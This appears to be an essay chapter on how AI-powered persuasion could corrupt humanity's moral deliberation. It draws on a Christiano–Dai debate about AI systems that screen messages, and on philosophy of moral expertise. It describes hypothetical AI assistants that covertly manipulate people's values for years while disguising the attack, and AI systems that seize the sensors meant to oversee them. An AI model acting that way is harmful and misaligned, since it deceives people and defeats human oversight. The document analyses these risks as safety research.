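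Courts acted against the tobacco companies only decades later. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, a 1998 settlement dissolved three of the industry's research bodies, including the successor to the 1954 committee, and the 2006 judgment barred the companies from reviving them. Judge Kessler also ordered the companies to publish corrections, which ran in 2017 and 2018 after years of appeals, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

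Participants in a long reflection could require researchers to register experiments and surveys, including surveys of people's moral intuitions. They couldn't do the same for moral arguments, because nobody can list in advance all the arguments that bear on a question. A reader who receives four good arguments for a conclusion can ask who chose them, but she couldn't use a register to find out how many others there are.

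## Moral discussion screened by AI: the exchange between Paul Christiano and Wei Dai

Nobody can list every argument that bears on a moral question, but a participant could have her own AI system inspect each argument before she reads it. In 2021 Paul Christiano and Wei Dai argued on the forum LessWrong about whether this would work. Christiano had helped devise AI debate, and Dai, a computer engineer, had written about such problems for years.

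Christiano and Dai were discussing a story Christiano had written about a future in which people judge AI systems by whether the results look good. AI runs factories, investments and armies that nobody understands. People respond to each failure by adding sensors and auditors, until the AI systems take control of the sensors. Dai asked why the people in the story didn't go "collectively insane" first, as nations, factions and individuals aimed AI-powered propaganda at one another. Christiano answered that by the time AI could do that much damage, most people's own AI systems would be keeping such propaganda away from them. Dai asked how they could do that unless everyone retreated into a bubble of trusted people and AI systems.

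### Judging the message instead of the sender

Christiano expected several protections to work together. People would ignore most messages from strangers, and nobody could force them to look at one. Automated systems would read the rest first and tell the recipient what effect each message was meant to have. Senders would also put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm.

The screening depends on the attacker and defender having similar skill. An attacker chooses a message because it predicts the message will change the reader's mind for reasons she wouldn't endorse. A defender that is equally good at predicting her reactions can make the same prediction and warn her. Even if the attacker writes a thousand drafts and sends the most effective one, the defender only has to assess the one that arrives. Christiano therefore thinks that recognising a manipulative message takes about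 as much skill as creating one.

He prefers this to guessing whether the sender is malicious or compromised. A friend whom a persuader has won over may sincerely pass on a manipulative argument, so a check on her honesty would find nothing wrong. A system that looks at the message can explain the error in a false claim, or help the reader follow whatever policy she prefers if the message contains a threat.

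In this content-based defence, the reader's AI system examines the arguments for her. She no longer has to judge every sender, but anyone who captures her system controls what she reads and what she thinks of it.

Deposits help when the defender notices manipulation late or only occasionally. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of gaining the attacker $1,000, so it is worth $100 on average. If the defender later proves manipulation in 5% of cases, a deposit of more than $2,000 makes the attack unprofitable. But if the arbiter wrongly convicts honest senders 1% of the time, a deposit that size costs them about $20 per message on average. An unknown thinker with a strange idea and little money might not send it. The arbiter also needs a way to prove manipulation, which is much easier for a false statistic than for a bad moral argument.

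Christiano admitted that people would differ in how careful they were. He expected the most easily manipulated people to lose their influence over the future for a time, but often to regain it later through states that cared about their welfare. He thought the problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, though not especially hard in principle, and compared it to computer security.

In a similar online discussion, one participant hoped that an AI adviser would notice when a letter was one-sided and offer counterarguments. The other replied that people also fall for bad counterarguments, so reading the ones an AI had found might be no safer than reading the letter. Friends might stop sending their ideas, for fear that the recipient's AI would talk the recipient into the opposite view. The first participant estimated that solving AI persuasion would lower the risk of an existential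 catastrophe by about 1 in 1,000, roughly 100 times less than the risk from AI systems with the wrong aims. He thought disaster required that people chose to use AI this way, and also that either AI was better at persuading than at defending or people chose not to defend themselves. The other thought the risk from wrong aims was only one to five times as large.

### An attack that looks like ordinary philosophy

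Dai asked Christiano to imagine that Dai had told his AI assistant to get Christiano to adopt a certain religion, ideology or moral theory and spread it to his friends. The assistant would talk to Christiano in Dai's name, for years if necessary, and avoid looking like an attack. Dai asked for an example of a sentence that Christiano's system might use to warn him, and how the system would tell this conversation from a normal one about ethics.

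He then sketched his own answer. Christiano's system could keep a model of what an uncompromised Dai would naturally say, and treat anything far outside it as evidence that someone had compromised him. But people also change their minds honestly, so the system would have to predict that too. If Dai reached an unexpected conclusion by himself, his own AI might warn him that sharing it would make Christiano's system more likely to judge him compromised and might get him blocked. What people could say to each other would then depend on what the filters predicted they would think.

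Some invented figures show how this could get worse over time. Suppose a persuader has compromised 1% of speakers, and half of these voice a surprising new moral view in a given year. The table shows how much suspicion a filter should place on anyone who voices such a view.

| Honest speakers who voice a surprising new view | Chance that someone who voices one is compromised |
|---|---|
| 2% | 20% |
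| 1% | 34% |
| 0.2% | 72% |

At first, four out of five people under suspicion are honest. As honest people learn to keep quiet, a larger share of those who still speak up are compromised, so the filter is more justified in treating them as suspect, and more of the honest people keep quiet.

Dai worried most that people could never repair a bad model, because nobody could tell whether a proposed improvement was meant to help or to weaken the defence. He also expected some people to ask their AI systems to protect their values from change. A system that couldn't tell moral progress from corruption would block both.

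People already try to tell from a text whether a person wrote it. In another thread, a participant concluded that a comment came from a bot, partly because it referred to an earlier point that its account had never made and mostly reworded what Dai had said. An assistant with years to spend on one reader would probably make fewer such mistakes.

Christiano said that he didn't have a model of the speaker in mind and would look at the effects of the message. Dai replied that the conclusion might be false in a way that neither Christiano nor his system could detect. Detecting the error would require solving what Dai calls metaphilosophy, which here means knowing which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true philosophical conclusions.

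For example, a persuader might spend a year weakening someone's belief that she owes more to her own children than to strangers. It could point out that evolution would have given her this belief whether or not it was true. Philosophers disagree about when such arguments succeed. Her AI system could predict quite accurately that the argument would weaken her belief, but it couldn't tell her whether the argument should. Even if the system predicts her reactions as well as the persuader does, it can catch a message that works for a bad reason only if it knows which reasons are bad.

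Training makes this harder. Barnes's essay described a gap between training a model to persuade and training it to explain correctly. A commenter on the essay thought this gap was widest in philosophy, because there is little agreement on what makes a philosophical explanation correct.

Christiano said he had been thinking of people going about their ordinary business. In his scenario, humanity puts off most moral deliberation until the period of rapid technological change is over. He asked whether people would really stop arguing about values during that period and whether communities could recover their trust in one another afterwards. The first question worried him more. In a long reflection, though, the postponed deliberation would be under way, so the second question matters at least as much.

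### Correcting for a message's effect

Christiano also gave a simple model of how an AI system could act on a person's values while someone was trying to distort them. It uses three quantities:

- *X* is the judgment she would reach after an ideal process of reflection.
- *X′* is the judgment she actually reaches, in the real world and among other people.
- *X″* is her AI system's best guess at *X* after it has seen *X′*.

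An attacker sends a message to distort *X′*, hoping to distort *X″* as well. Christiano claims that if her system knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't push *X″* in any direction it can predict. This is because a system that could foresee its estimate rising would already have raised it.

Suppose the judgment is how strongly she supports a proposal, from 0 to 100. Her system estimates that ideal reflection would bring her to 40, and it normally moves its estimate halfway towards whatever she reports. She then reads a message that both the attacker and the system predict will add 20 points to her answer, and she reports 60. Without adjusting for the message, the system would raise its estimate to 50. Instead, it subtracts the predicted 20 points from her answer, and its estimate stays at 40. If the effect of the message varies from person to person, her answer is also a poorer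 guide to *X*, and the system should give it less weight.

The correction keeps her AI system from acting on the manipulation, but she still believes the answer is 60. If the system keeps acting as though the answer were 40, it is overruling her based on its own theory of what she would think under better conditions. This might be acceptable when it manages her investments, but it is much harder to accept in a long reflection, which exists so that people can decide such things for themselves.

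Christiano listed three ways reality is more complicated. First, nobody has defined the ideal process. Second, an AI system's deference to a person involves more than treating her opinion as evidence. Third, other people's behaviour also carries information about the right answer, and the attacker may have some of this information when the defender may not.

He concentrated on the last of these and conceded that an attacker could exploit it. The attacker drafts several things that a person might naturally say and sends whichever pushes the reader furthest towards the attacker's conclusion. Each message is natural, but the errors add up. The defender can see that each message pushes her towards the conclusion, but not the drafts the attacker threw away.

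Suppose that natural messages push her either way equally often, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of ten drafts would move her by nearly 8 points on average. One honest message in 16 would be at least that strong, so a single one is not proof of an attack. But an honest sender would average that much over five messages in a row only about three times in 10,000, so the defender would soon notice. Christiano expects a defender to catch the attack this way.

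The calculation assumes that honest messages don't, on average, push her in any one direction. But if the people writing to her know something she doesn't, and it supports the conclusion, their honest messages will also keep pushing her toward it. The defender then can't tell whether she is learning or someone is selecting what she hears. Christiano thinks this can happen only when the right answer depends on things that other people know and she and her system don't, or when she wants to defer to a process that includes other people.

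In a long reflection, both conditions would hold most of the time. People talk about values partly because others have lived through things they haven't, such as poverty, illness or raising a disabled child. A participant who discounted all steady pressure from such people would be safe from this attack but learn very little from them.

### Keeping deliberation apart from competition

Christiano returned to the problem in an essay on how to separate deliberation from competition. Deliberation is how people work out what they want, by thinking, learning from one another and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, campaigning, advertising and fighting wars. He hopes that people will eventually leave competition to AI systems that serve them faithfully, so that the results of competition don't determine what humanity comes to value.

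Persuasion belongs to both. If Alice and Bob deliberate together, each can learn from the other's experience, and each has a motive to mislead the other. Each also has a reason to become smarter quickly, before the other does, even if both would rather take their time. Christiano didn't think that building AI systems that faithfully serve their users would solve this, and he wasn't sure that anything would. He offered some partial measures:

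1. Alice and Bob could deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time, and meet again when they are ready.
2. They could agree early on not to race ahead and not to use certain kinds of manipulation. Larger societies could adopt similar norms, or divide into communities that each have such an agreement.
3. After a separation, they could share details of their histories, or each join a new community built for the purpose, so that the other could check what had influenced them.

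Separation also has drawbacks. Either of them might come back as an opponent, and the other would find it hard to negotiate in good faith. Christiano also thinks competition now keeps people somewhat honest. A community with bad habits of reasoning normally loses ground to others, but one with guaranteed resources and no outside contact could stay wrong indefinitely. He would like to keep some safe forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live.

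One commenter expected persuasion to become powerful enough to block deliberation except in small groups whose members trusted one another. Mutual mistrust would keep these groups from passing on their insights to anyone else. This resembles the bubble that Dai had asked about. Small groups are also less likely to include someone who has been compromised. If each person has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that nobody in a group is compromised is about 90% for ten people, 37% for 100, and almost zero for 1,000.

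A small group can keep manipulators out, but it also loses most of the people who might correct it. If humanity divided into thousands of such groups, each might reach a sincere conclusion about what to value, and none would have a good reason to believe the others.

### No eye exam for morality

Christiano's defender has to know which changes of mind a person would endorse, and a reader who relies on sources has to know whose moral judgment is good. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that there is no independent way to check moral judgment. In a passage quoted in Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, she writes that "we possess no analogue to an eye exam". An optician can test people's eyesight without settling any dispute about what they saw, but anyone who tests moral judgment has to decide first which moral answers are correct.

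This weakens both defences. Without a list of right answers, software can't score a speaker's past moral claims, and a reader can't measure how often she accepts false moral arguments, which she needs to know to decide how far to trust her own approval. Sherman (2014) writes in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* that McGrath's arguments imply he can't regard his own moral judgment as more credible than that of the people who disagree with him, a conclusion he challenges.

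The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains which subjects have this problem. In some subjects, a novice can test the experts directly, for example by handing a supposed axe-thrower an axe and pointing at a target. In others, she can only test them indirectly, through another subject that relies on theirs. She can't judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it and she can see that their reactors work. Nguyen calls a subject with neither kind of test a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise experts. He thinks morality and art are likely examples, and perhaps philosophy.

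Nguyen also mentions number theory as a field in which a novice can't tell a good proof from nonsense. Proof assistants have since given novices a way to check formal proofs, but nobody has built anything comparable for moral premises.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that expert moral advice is useless, because a novice can't identify a moral expert and an expert doesn't need one. Nguyen replies that hardly anyone is a complete moral novice. Someone with fairly good judgment may know that a friend usually reaches the same conclusions faster, and rely on her in an emergency. Someone who knows that he misjudges racial jokes can ask a friend whose judgment he trusts on other moral questions. People also rely on friends to tell them when they are behaving badly, and can take some reassurance when those friends say nothing.

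Judging advisers by whether they agree with us causes a different problem. Suppose a person is right about 70 out of 100 yes-or-no moral questions. An adviser who is right about 95 of them, and whose errors are unrelated to hers, would agree with her on only 68 on average. Another adviser agrees with her on 95, and his five disagreements fall at random among the 100 questions. He would be right about only 68 on average, but she would choose him. If she had been right about only 40 questions, the first adviser would agree with her on only 41 on average.

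Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber. Someone with poor moral judgment picks poor advisers, who make his judgment worse, and this can happen even if he is careful and sincere. A member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose an adviser who takes him further in the same direction. People with opposed values also can't settle a dispute by consulting experts, because they will choose different ones.

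Nguyen thinks that people can still recognise someone better than themselves. A person may find that an adviser repeatedly offers new arguments that she accepts on reflection and that make her old opinions seem naive. A friend may explain her own intuitions better than she can, or point out things in a painting that she had missed and then sees for herself. These signs work between honest people. But each is also an experience of being persuaded, so an AI system trained to be as persuasive as possible could learn to produce all three and seem wiser than she is.

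### Whether to defer anyway

Many people find it odd to defer to someone else on a moral question. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of the bioethics podcast that Pierson and Gibert host, McGrath gave the example of a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but becomes a vegetarian because his wife tells him it is immoral. Nobody would find it odd if he turned left on her advice because she has a better sense of direction. McGrath distinguishes moral deference from relying on someone who merely knows more facts, as when a student accepts a history professor's word about which Nazi was the worst because the professor knows what each of them did.

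McGrath's earlier paper, *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), treats the oddness of moral deference as a problem for people who believe that moral questions have objective answers. If such answers exist, some people should be better at finding them, and deferring to those people should seem as natural as deferring to a physicist. On the podcast, she said that moral deference is in principle no worse than any other kind and can give people knowledge. The difficulty is finding out whom to defer to. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation, that moral deference seems suspicious because it resembles deferring to someone no better placed to judge than you are.

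The philosopher David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*. He argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so they are sometimes morally required to defer to a better judge. If a woman judges 70% of hard cases correctly and her adviser judges 90% correctly, following the adviser cuts her risk of acting wrongly in such cases from 30% to 10%.

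Capture changes this calculation. Suppose that a captured adviser always steers her wrong. Her risk when she follows him is then:

chance of capture + (1 − chance of capture) × 10%

This passes 30% once the chance of capture is above about 22%, and from then on she should rely on her own judgment.

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Robert Howell accepts that deferring might almost always be the right thing to do when working out the answer alone would be burdensome. He argues that reaching the answer without deferring would still have been better. This seems especially true of a long reflection. A society that adopted the correct values because a reliable machine stated them would avoid a terrible mistake, but its members might not understand what they had chosen or notice if the machine later changed.

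Other philosophers have looked for the independent check that McGrath says is missing. One proposal is to judge moral advisers by whether the lives of people who follow their advice get better or worse. This could expose a cruel or reckless adviser, but it would miss advice that improved the follower's life at someone else's expense or did harm only centuries later. Participants would also have to agree on what counts as an improvement.

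Sinhababu, in *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions*, suggests sorting the psychological processes that produce beliefs into kinds and measuring how often each kind produces true beliefs. Researchers would then use that rate to estimate the probability that a moral belief produced the same way is true. Suppose they found that people who changed their minds about yes-or-no questions after short conversations with an AI system were right only half the time. Someone who adopted a moral view after such a conversation should then give it little extra credence, even if nobody could say whether the view itself was true.

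Testing a process of persuasion on questions that people can check partly answers Dai, because it can show that the process is unreliable without a theory of which philosophical arguments are sound. But it assumes that a process works about as well on moral questions as on checkable ones. An attacker could be honest only about the checkable questions, so a good score on them is much weaker evidence about the process than a bad score.

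Cholbi doubts that any check could be neutral, arguing in another essay that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on which moral theory is right. If so, participants who wanted to certify an adviser, human or machine, would first have to settle some of the questions they wanted advice about.
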